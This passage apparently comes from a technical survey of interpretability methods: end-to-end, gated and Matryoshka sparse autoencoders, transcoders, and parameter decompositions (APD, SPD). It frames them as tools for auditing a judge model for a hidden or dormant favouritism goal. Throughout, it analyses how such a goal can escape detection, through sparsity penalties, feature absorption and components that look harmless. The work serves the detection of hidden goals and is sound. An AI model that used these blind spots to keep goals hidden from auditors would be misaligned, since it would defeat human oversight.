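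The transcoders worked much better under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on clean inputs raised cross-entropy by as little as 0.18 on clean inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when errors could accumulate. Those trained with accumulating errors raised it by 0.32 when errors could accumulate and by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. The network's own cross-entropy was 2.71. Transcoders that reproduced what each block does should have worked about equally well under both conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the result as "a compensatory strategy", in which the transcoders learn to correct one another's mistakes as well as imitate the blocks.

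Training each transcoder separately reduced the problem. These transcoders raised cross-entropy by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced one block and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. The researchers who made this comparison were presenting a rival method, VPD, and they trained their KL transcoders without a downstream reconstruction term, so it is unclear how much that term would have helped. An auditor can still use the same test. If a decomposition that replaces many layers works only in the arrangement used to train it, its low KL is poor evidence that its parts match the network's.

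### Latents that change with the seed

If many routes lead to the same output, chance may determine which one training finds. Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the choice of text. The latents of the plain end-to-end SAEs differed substantially between seeds, while those of the ordinary and downstream SAEs were much more similar.

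Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar gap for transcoders. They matched each latent with the most similar one from another run, measured by the cosine similarity between their dictionary vectors (1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). The average similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained to reconstruct the output of a single MLP block, and 0.44 for those trained on the network's final output. For transcoders that write to several layers, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35.

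Ordinary SAEs can be unstable too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. 30% of the latents had a close match in the other run. They also trained nine SAEs on a smaller model and found that about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so an auditor with only one of the other dictionaries would have missed them.

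These results are compatible with the stability that Braun and colleagues reported. Their SAEs had smaller dictionaries and used the sum-of-latents penalty. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds with smaller dictionaries than with large ones, and with this penalty than with the TopK rule. But an auditor shouldn't assume that adding a downstream term will make the latents of a large modern SAE reproducible.

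Whether this matters depends on what changes between runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones contributed little to the network's predictions. Removing them affected the loss much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those activate.

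The vectors of the unstable latents differed individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Training with different seeds often seems to divide up the same region in different ways, rather than find unrelated things. This is more reassuring for finding out what information an activation contains than for interpreting latents one by one.

An auditor should be careful not to dismiss the unstable latents as unimportant. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their importance by average loss on ordinary text, and a latent for a goal that the model rarely acts on would also activate rarely and contribute little to that average.

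Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an SAE can perform well with much less training data than it needs to learn reproducible latents. They trained ordinary SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a run with 5 million tokens came fairly close to the 500-million-token run in how well it preserved the model's next-token predictions, but only 2.2% of its latents closely matched a latent in the larger run. That share rose to 16.9% with 25 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million, although there was little room left for the predictions to improve.

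Looser matching gives a higher rate of agreement. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder vectors and matching separately by decoder vectors gave the same counterpart for 66.6% of latents. But a counterpart can have quite a different meaning. In another SAE, a latent for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one for mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove conditions under which two runs with different amounts of data should end up with the same latents. Both runs must target the same loss, have enough data to estimate it, and come close to minimising it. Every dictionary that minimises the loss must also contain the same latents, apart from their order. This last condition is called identifiability, and more data can't supply it if different sets of latents minimise the loss. Their experiments did not include KL-trained SAEs, but Braun and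 colleagues found that very different dictionaries achieved about the same output, which suggests that the plain end-to-end loss may not meet this condition.

### A short finetune, and a broader target

End-to-end training might have remained too expensive for large models. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of its benefit is available at a much lower price. The recipe is to train an SAE in the ordinary way and add the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

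½(‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

α is the current reconstruction error divided by the current KL, so the two terms always have equal weight. This finetuning removed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy increase. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with 500 million training tokens in total, it matched or beat training end-to-end from the start at L0s of 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time, but did worse at an L0 of 20. The full end-to-end SAEs here also used reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so they differ from both of Braun and colleagues' versions.

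When Karvonen dropped the reconstruction term and finetuned on KL alone, the output was no better on new text, and the activations were reconstructed considerably less accurately.

Karvonen found that a rank-two change to the SAE's weights, which can adjust the latents along only a couple of shared directions, produced more than half of the finetune's improvement. Several other small corrections helped by similar amounts, but combining them with the finetune added little. This suggests that much of the ordinary SAE's excess loss, which end-to-end training reduces, comes from a simple, systematic error. If so, a fall in KL after finetuning doesn't mean the dictionary represents many mechanisms it lacked before.

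Better predictions did not reliably make the latents more useful. Karvonen evaluated the SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of interpretability tests. One test measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its location, without altering others, such as its language. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout did notably worse on this test and several others than ordinary SAEs, despite similar cross-entropy. The finetuned SAEs improved on some tests and declined on others. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may suffer because it has to process neighbouring tokens together instead of shuffled activations. Another possibility is that the end-to-end latents represent the model's computation more faithfully, but the computation itself mixes concepts that the tests reward separating. The scores can't show which explanation is correct.

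Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers first trained the SAEs on reconstruction, then finetuned "a select few" with a version of Karvonen's loss. An auditor who downloads a dictionary from this collection should therefore check whether it was finetuned this way.

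Deshpande takes a different approach with decoder-preserving SAEs. The idea is to preserve what someone could learn from the activation, whether or not the network's current output depends on it. For a batch of activations X, imagine fitting a linear model to predict some quantity y for each token, with a penalty on large weights. The predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

Here n is the number of tokens, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on the linear model's weights. The corresponding matrix for the SAE's reconstructions is K_X̂. Training penalises both the usual reconstruction error and the difference between K_X y and K_X̂ y over many random choices of y. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the difference by 10.6% to 11.4% without worsening reconstruction.

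The network's weights are fixed, so unlike a linear model fitted to the SAE's output, they don't adjust when the SAE changes an activation. If the SAE rotated every activation in the same way, newly fitted linear models would do as well as before, but the network's weights would act on the wrong directions. For this reason, Deshpande keeps the reconstruction error in the loss, and the method doesn't guarantee anything about the network's behaviour. The earlier results on name prediction showed that average KL can improve slightly while performance on a specific task gets worse.

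For an auditor, the more interesting version gives extra weight to quantities chosen in advance. Deshpande derives the cost of omitting a direction in a simplified case, where the only limit is how many directions the reconstruction can keep. If the variance along a direction is v and its chosen weight is w, the cost is

w × (v/(v + λ))²

In the two-coordinate example with λ = 1, equal weights give a penalty of 0.98 for losing the large coordinate and 0.04 for losing the small one, so the method would still drop the small one, which determines the judge's answer. An auditor who suspected favouritism could give more weight to quantities that depend on the small coordinate, and a weight above about 24.5 would reverse the choice. This protects only the quantities the auditor thought to include. In an experiment on artificial data, weighting a chosen group of quantities reduced their median distortion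 by 25.3% compared with ordinary training.

### A goal that stays dormant during training

End-to-end training has an advantage over ordinary training on coverage, one of the four conditions for inferring absence, because a low KL shows that the latents carry most of the information the network needs for its predictions on the text tested. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, later layers also had no access to the prompt except through the dictionary, because the SAE replaced the whole activation at layer 6 for every token. But the dictionary doesn't describe what those layers do with the latents. They could still combine two harmless latents into favouritism, as in the earlier example of the judge that compares writing styles.

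The method provides only a limited test of ablation faithfulness. Each training step checks the output after removing everything the SAE fails to reproduce, but not after removing only part of it. Lee and Heimersheim's results are mildly encouraging. When they moved activations gradually towards the plain end-to-end SAE's reconstruction, the average KL stayed low at first and rose sharply only after a distance of about 50 (two typical activations are about 82 apart). However, this covers only one straight path through the remainder, and they didn't test removing some directions while keeping others.

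Correct reading is harder to judge. The downstream version did well on automatic explanations, but a latent that has moved onto an unused coordinate could have a clear explanation and still misrepresent the computation. The downstream term makes this less likely, as does training with several seeds and checking which findings recur.

The most serious weakness is the limited range of inputs. Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, so a goal that never affects the network's behaviour on the training text has no functional importance.

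The judge can show what the loss does with such a goal. Suppose the small coordinate still records whether the model under review resembles the judge, but now affects the grade on only a fraction r of tokens. A later layer decides when, using other parts of the prompt, so the SAE can't tell in advance which tokens matter. To preserve the goal, it needs latents that record the resemblance on every token, with some value v. Their contribution to the average loss is

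r × KL(v) + φv

where KL(v) is the divergence on the tokens where the goal acts. When v is zero, the judge says "yes" on those tokens with a probability of 50% instead of 98.2% (or 1.8%). Raising v slightly from there reduces the divergence at a rate of 8 × (0.982 − 0.5), or about 3.86 nats per unit. The latents are therefore worth keeping only if 3.86r is greater than φ. Braun and colleagues' plain end-to-end SAE used φ = 3/768, or about 0.0039. With that setting, the loss is lowest when the SAE drops the coordinate entirely, unless the goal acts on more than about one token in a thousand. If the training text never triggers it, r is zero, and any sparsity penalty is enough to remove it.

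An ordinary SAE does better in this case if its dictionary has room for both coordinates. Its reconstruction error is (0.5 − v)², which falls at a rate of 1 per unit of v when v is zero, regardless of r. That easily outweighs a penalty of similar size. End-to-end training is attractive because it doesn't preserve what has no effect on the output, but this also makes it worse than ordinary training at preserving the ingredients of a dormant goal. The downstream term restores some protection, because activations carry much of their content forward from layer to layer, so losing the coordinate would usually cause errors in later layers. But the example of GPT-2 small's direction of greatest variance shows that an SAE with this term can still discard a prominent part of the activation.

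An auditor can try to make r larger by training on text that might trigger the goal. With Karvonen's finetune, this takes fairly little compute, since the auditor could start from an existing SAE and use the last few million training tokens for suspicious prompts, such as reviews of models closely related to the judge. This helps only if some of the prompts trigger the goal.

It may also be worth training an ordinary SAE on the same layer and examining what it retains that the end-to-end SAE discards. That material is a natural place to look for a mechanism that the training text didn't activate, though most of it will probably be harmless. Braun and colleagues could interpret some of the latents in the ordinary SAE's cluster of 593 at layer 10, but found no common theme among them.

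## Gated and Matryoshka dictionaries

An ordinary SAE has two well-known faults: it underestimates how strongly its latents are active, and some latents fail to activate on inputs they seem to cover. The gated SAE addresses the first fault with a different encoder, and the Matryoshka SAE addresses the second by ordering the dictionary from general latents to specific ones. Both are normally still trained on reconstruction rather than on the network's output, so any gain in functional faithfulness is indirect.

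### Shrinkage and the gated encoder

Suppose an SAE has a single latent whose dictionary vector already points the right way, and the activation has length 1 in that direction. If λ = 1, the loss for a latent value f is

(1 − f)² + f

A value of 1 reconstructs the activation perfectly but gives a loss of 1. Training settles at ½, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.75. More generally, a latent whose correct value is a settles at a − λ/2, or at zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Researchers call this systematic underestimate shrinkage, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with the one-latent case.

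Shrinkage can distort the output even if the dictionary is right. The judge's small coordinate is +0.5 or −0.5. With λ = 0.5, the latents for it would shrink to 0.25. The logit would then be 2 instead of 4, and the probability of "yes" would be 88.1% instead of 98.2%. An auditor who ran the judge on the reconstruction would see a weaker bias than the judge has.

The sparsity penalty helps to decide which latents should be active, but it has no useful role in deciding how large they should be. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into two paths:

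g = W_gate(x − b) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + b_mag)

A latent takes its value from m if its entry in g is positive, and is zero otherwise. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, which keeps the encoder small. So the two paths respond to the same directions but can differ in scale and offset.

The gate is either open or closed, so gradient-based training can't adjust it smoothly through the reconstruction error. The loss has three terms to get around this:

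‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the positive entries of g) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate path. The last term is an auxiliary loss that counteracts this penalty, which could otherwise close gates that the reconstruction needs. In this term, x̂_gate is a second reconstruction made from the positive entries of g instead of the latents. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its shrunken values don't affect the dictionary.

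In the one-latent example, the gate value still settles at ½, which is enough because it only has to be positive. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can reach the correct value of 1. Weak directions can still disappear, because the gate closes when the correct value is λ/2 or less. With λ = 1, a gated SAE would drop the judge's small coordinate, as an ordinary SAE would.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ordinary SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. The gated loss takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. The gated SAEs recovered more of the loss for a given L0 at every site tested, and at many sites they needed about half as many active latents to recover the same amount. Human raters who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gated latents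 scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent, shrinkage went away but most of the gap between it and the gated SAE remained. They concluded that gated training also finds better directions. They did not test whether the network uses these directions as variables in its computation. Gated training therefore gives an auditor fewer latents to read per token, but its latents may not match the network's mechanisms more closely.

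Newer encoders have largely replaced the gated one. Because its two paths share directions, a gated encoder is equivalent to a single path whose output is zero below a threshold and jumps to a positive value above it. JumpReLU SAEs learn such a threshold directly for each latent. On Gemma 2 9B, *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that JumpReLU SAEs give more faithful reconstructions than gated SAEs at any given sparsity and take less compute to train. The main alternatives are TopK and BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) treats ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU as the widely used released designs and replaces their fixed rules with a trainable curve. This improves reconstruction at the same L0, and training still optimises reconstruction.

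### Latents that go silent

A latent for a suspicious concept can be inactive even when the concept is present, so an auditor can be wrong to treat inactivity as a sign of absence. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using the first letter of a word as a property that is easy to check.

In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. Latent 1085, a latent for "short", was active instead. To test whether it carried the missing information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to labelled activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The vector of latent 1085 had a component in this direction about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short"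 as latent 6510 usually was on the words that activated it, so it contributed a similar amount in this direction.

Ablating latent 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's vector, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was still using the fact that the word starts with S, but the latent that seemed to represent this fact was inactive. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

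Absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature always comes with another. Let u be a unit direction for "starts with S" and v a perpendicular unit direction for "short". The activation for "short" contains u + v. An SAE that uses a separate latent for each direction needs two latents with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE that uses one latent pointing halfway between u and v needs a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct u + v perfectly, but the second is sparser, provided its "starts with S" latent is inactive.

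Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. An SAE with four latents recovered them all when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped activating where both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces them.

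Feature splitting is a related but milder problem. In another of these SAEs, "starts with L" had split into two latents, one for capital letters and one for lower case. An auditor who finds both loses no information. But a wide dictionary may split "punctuation mark" into latents for commas, full stops and question marks without keeping a general one, so a search for the general concept would find nothing.

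For the judge, the general latent might represent "this model belongs to my family", and a specific one might represent a particular sibling model. If the specific latent has absorbed the family direction, the general latent won't activate on any review of that sibling. More reviews of that sibling won't reveal the error, because absorption leaves out whole categories of cases rather than a random selection. Absorption may also partly explain why so many deception latents stayed inactive in *The Secret Agenda*, though nobody appears to have checked. Chanin and colleagues warn about applications that need latents to track bias or deceptive behaviour fully.

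### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, must reconstruct each activation several times, with progressively larger parts of its dictionary. For a list of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M, the loss is

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + auxiliary term

where x̂ᵢ uses only the first mᵢ latents. The auxiliary term keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. In the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all 65,536.

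This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent, and the "short" latent appears only in larger ones. On the word "short", the smallest dictionary has to approximate u + v without the "short" latent. The squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active with a value of 1, and 2 if it is inactive. This increase in error exceeds the sparsity penalty that absorption would avoid, unless that penalty is large.

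The argument depends on the early latent pointing in the right direction, which the loss doesn't guarantee. If the smallest dictionary had only one latent, and a fifth of the words starting with S were "short", the direction with the least squared error would lean about 13 degrees from u towards v. *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical analysis of when absorption sets in, therefore needs an extra assumption to show that the first latent matches the general feature. *C²R* (2026) criticises the method for lacking a clear theoretical explanation, and proposes penalising redundant latent activity directly.

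The method works well on the cases it was designed for. Bussmann and colleagues first built a tree of artificial features in 20 dimensions, in which each specific feature occurred only with its more general parent. The ordinary SAE's parent latent turned off when one of its children was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent stayed on. The Matryoshka SAE's latents also closely matched the true features.

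In a four-layer language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own latents and no longer activated the one for female words, so the larger dictionary did not show that the model treats Lily as a female name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a specific latent for each name and a general one that was also active on both.

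The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million training tokens. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. At higher L0s, the cross-entropy of the model's predictions was comparable even though reconstruction was less accurate. Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents may capture the model's own representations better. But their other experiments point to a tradeoff between cross-entropy and absorption. When they gave more weight to reconstruction with the full dictionary, in a shorter training run, cross-entropy improved to about the BatchTopK level but absorption got worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five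 had a similar effect.

### How far the improvement extends

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures. At L0s between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, including absorption, but did worse than TopK and BatchTopK on loss recovered. Fidelity was also a poor guide to absorption, since Gated SAEs recovered more loss than a type trained with a gradually changing sparsity penalty but consistently had more absorption.

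One of the tests measures how well ablating latents removes a classifier's bias. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which profession and gender were correlated, so it partly learned gender instead. They then ablated a small set of gender-related latents, often 20, and measured how much better the classifier identified professions. Matryoshka SAEs did clearly better than the others on Gemma-2-2B, and generally improved as the dictionary grew, while most other types got worse.

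An auditor who hopes to catch rare features needs a large dictionary, but with most designs a larger dictionary makes the general latents less reliable. Absorption increased with dictionary size for every SAE type that Karvonen and colleagues tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

The advantage depends on the model. It did not appear in the profession test on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents the relevant concepts too weakly. Bussmann and colleagues also found no significant advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which board features to look for.

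Artificial data allows a more direct check because its features are known exactly. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. The Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents but poor reconstruction, and no design recovered the features perfectly. The features were linear directions by construction, which is the case SAEs are designed for, so real models are likely to be harder.

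The recommended SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, one for every four features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. If they are right, even an SAE without absorption would lack a separate latent for many features, and a hidden goal could easily be one of them.

Matryoshka latents can also weaken without turning off completely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which uses images to judge similarity between latents, describes a "soft" form of absorption. When a general and a specific latent are both active, the general one tends to respond more weakly as the specific one responds more strongly. Matryoshka training makes latents less likely to turn off completely, but it remains prone to this weakening. An auditor who flags inputs only when the general latent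 exceeds a threshold could therefore miss the clearest cases.

An auditor also can't tell from the order of the dictionary which specific latents belong to which general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that earlier hierarchical SAEs, including Matryoshka, learn their latents independently, and that the similarity scores used afterwards to pair them don't reliably find true hierarchies. If the judge's dictionary has a latent for the judge's model family, the auditor still has to search for the latents that represent particular sibling models.

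### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

A Matryoshka SAE may also learn different latents from one training run to the next. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a small core of latents that remain useful when training restarts. They used the network's output to choose the core, but still trained each SAE on reconstruction.

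One method trains a Matryoshka SAE and then scores the latents in its smallest dictionary. On each token, the score is the latent's value multiplied by the slope of the next-token loss along its dictionary vector, ignoring the sign. This estimates how much the latent matters to the prediction. A latent's overall score is a high percentile of its scores across many tokens, such as the 99th. The smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total becomes the core of the next SAE. That SAE keeps only the directions these latents respond to, which stay frozen, and learns everything else from scratch.

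Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven such cycles on Gemma-2-2B and kept the 197 latents that were in the core after each of the last two cycles. As a check, they trained another SAE with a random core of the same size, and it gradually stopped using that core. SAEs built around the distilled core improved on several SAEBench measures, particularly absorption and the test of changing one fact about a city without changing others. Automatic explanations got much worse at the lowest L0s.

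Latents from Matryoshka training can still be redundant or hard to interpret, and they can still merge separate concepts, such as "red" and "triangle", into one. Bussmann and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors to see how far a few shared parts could account for them. It explained 42% of the variance among Matryoshka vectors, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. A lower figure is better because it means less shared structure, but 42% is still substantial. Matryoshka training also doesn't ensure that the same latents recur across runs or sparsity levels. Distillation only partly solves this, because a core latent's threshold and dictionary vector can change even though the direction it responds to is fixed.

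The core, a set of 197 latents that matter to the output and survive retraining, is a poor place for an auditor to look for a hidden goal. If a latent is active on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, its 99th-percentile score is zero, however much it matters on the tokens where it is active. Latents outside the smallest dictionary tend to be the specific ones, and they can't enter the core.

The slope can also be misleading when the network is confident. Suppose the judge correctly gives a passing grade with a probability of 98.2%. Removing the small coordinate would raise the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, an increase of 0.675. But the loss is almost flat at that point, so the score is only 0.5 × 8 × 0.018, or about 0.07. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that ablating each latent would measure its importance more directly but require more computation.

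### Searching for a named latent

If the first-letter results carried over to the judge's family latent, absorption would affect about 490 of every 1,000 relevant reviews with a BatchTopK SAE and about 50 with a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE would therefore avoid many false "not active" readings. The remaining 50 might all involve the same sibling model, so the auditor should test the latent on each known member of the family separately.

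A linear probe is often a better detector than an SAE when the auditor already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. None of the SAE latents that Chanin and colleagues examined recognised first letters as well as their probes did, and Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. An SAE's main advantage is that it can find concepts nobody thought to label.

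An auditor can also use a probe and a dictionary together. Suppose a probe shows that the judge's activations record family resemblance, but the family latent is inactive. The auditor can then train a second probe on the remainder, x − x̂. If it can't detect the resemblance there, the information is probably in other latents, through absorption or splitting, and the auditor can look for latents whose vectors have even a small component along the first probe's direction. If the second probe does detect the resemblance, the dictionary has failed to capture some of the information. In an ordinary SAE, however, shrinkage leaves part of every active latent's contribution in the remainder, so a probe might find the resemblance there even if the dictionary had a good latent for it. A gated or JumpReLU encoder largely removes this problem, but the Matryoshka SAE in the Gemma test still left 30% of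 the variance unexplained, and an auditor can probe that remainder only for concepts they have thought of.

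## Splitting the weights by attribution and by random ablation

An SAE's remainder changes with every input, so an auditor can never examine all of it. A network's weights are the same for every input, so if an auditor splits them into parts and checks that the parts add up to the original weights, the parts together must contain everything that training put into the network.

Braun and colleagues made this the first requirement of attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which they published in January 2025. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into parameter components, which are vectors of the same length that must add up to the original. A component can include weights from any number of layers, so it could contain everything the network uses to recall that the sky is blue, even if training had spread that fact over many neurons.

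Requiring the parts to sum to the original weights guarantees that no weight is left out, but not that each mechanism gets its own part. Suppose the judge has a third coordinate that triggers favouritism, but only on text the auditor doesn't have. The weights for the yes/no logit are (0, 8, 8). An SAE trained on the auditor's text has no reason to represent the third coordinate, whereas parameter components must include its weight of 8 somewhere. But the single part (0, 8, 8) gives the right sum, and so do the pairs (0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 8), or (0, 8, −3) and (0, 0, 11). These decompositions all behave identically on the auditor's text. The favouritism can therefore end up inside a part that the auditor has good reason to consider harmless.

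### Attribution and the top k components

Splitting the network's weights by neuron would also give parts that add up to the whole, but there would be many parts, and many of them would mix unrelated functions. Braun and colleagues therefore use three losses to look for the shortest description of what the network does on each input. If θ is the network's weights and P₁, …, P_C are the components, the faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C.

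The minimality loss takes two steps. APD first runs the network normally and calculates the slope of each output with respect to every weight. From these slopes it estimates each component's attribution, or how much the component contributes to the output on this input. (An exact answer would require running the network with every possible combination of components removed.) APD then adds up only the k components with the highest attributions, which gives a reduced set of weights κ, and runs the network again. The loss is

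D(f(x, θ), f(x, κ))

where f is the network's output on the input x and D measures the distance between two outputs. Training on this loss makes the chosen components better at reproducing the output by themselves. In some experiments the researchers matched hidden activations too, for the same reason as the downstream term in end-to-end SAEs.

The simplicity loss stops one component from absorbing the whole network. It is the sum of

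|λ|^p

over all the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with p between 0 and 1. Singular values are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix, and each piece responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. With p = ½, one piece of size 2 costs about 1.41, while two pieces of size 1 cost 2, so the loss favours components with fewer pieces.

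Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One was Elhage and colleagues' network, which passes five features through two dimensions. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and a column matters only when its feature is present, so the natural mechanisms are the five columns. APD found all five, whereas standard matrix factorisation can find at most two parts because the matrix has rank two. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too small. Training was brittle at this size, and worked only after they took the attributions from the decomposition rather than from the network.

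Another test used a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. The researchers called this compressed computation because the network seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers removed half of the components but kept the ones for the active inputs, the output changed only slightly. When the removed half included the components for the active inputs, the errors were large. Some components also computed part of a second function. This became more common when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, although APD still found components that used neurons in both.

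APD is impractical for much larger networks because each component is as big as the network itself. For a network with 100 million weights, 10,000 components would take a trillion numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues point out two more problems in their paper on APD's successor. APD gave the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, especially of k, and nobody would know the right k for a real model in advance. Slopes are also often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were removed, as they were for the confident judge.

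### Ablating by random amounts

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, keeps the sum requirement and changes most of the rest. It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each subcomponent responds to the direction v and produces the direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. Each of GPT-2 small's MLP matrices has about 2.4 million weights, but a subcomponent of one takes only 3,840 numbers to describe. Subcomponents that are always active together can be grouped into a full parameter component. The right groups were obvious in the toy models, so the researchers left automatic grouping for later work.

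SPD also replaces attributions and k with a learned causal importance, g. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts a value of g between 0 and 1 from how strongly the input matches v. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay in full, while 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. At each training step, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a random mask

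m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The mask therefore falls somewhere between g and 1. The full loss is

L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layerwise + β₃ × (sum of g^p)

The faithfulness loss is the same as in APD. L_random compares the network's output under the masked weights with its original output, using KL divergence for language models. L_layerwise does the same but masks only one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. Without the last term, SPD could set every g to 1 and never ablate anything. The β values set how much each term counts.

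To follow one forward pass, give the judge's large coordinate a slight effect, so that the weights are (0.05, 8, 8), and take an input with the activation (10, 0.5, 0). The original logit is 0.5 + 4 + 0 = 4.5. Suppose there is one subcomponent for each coordinate:

| Subcomponent | g | r | Mask m | Original contribution | Masked contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
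| (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0, 0, 8) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The masked logit is 4.3, and the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats. If SPD had wrongly given (0, 8, 0) an importance of 0 and drawn a mask of 0.3, the logit would have been 1.5 and the KL divergence 0.16 nats, so training would have raised that importance.

The subcomponent (0, 0, 8) could be the dormant favouritism. If its coordinate is zero on all the training text, no mask on it changes the output, so its importance settles at 0 and only the faithfulness loss keeps it in the decomposition. An auditor could still search for subcomponents with large weights that never become active. But nothing in training pushes those weights to stay separate from the others, so the search could find nothing.

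### Why the masks are random

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introduction to SPD, shows how a decomposition could activate fewer subcomponents than the computation needs if SPD always removed inactive subcomponents completely. For example, a 2×2 identity matrix returns its input unchanged and needs two subcomponents on every input. A decomposition could instead use many subcomponents with directions spaced around a circle, and the importance predictor could activate only the one closest to the input, so that one subcomponent is active instead of two. Filler subcomponents that are never active could then make all the subcomponents add up to the original matrix.

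With eight evenly spaced directions and an input along one of them, this cheat gives the right output if SPD removes everything inactive or removes nothing. With random masks, the root-mean-square error is as large as the correct output, so the random loss rules out the cheat.

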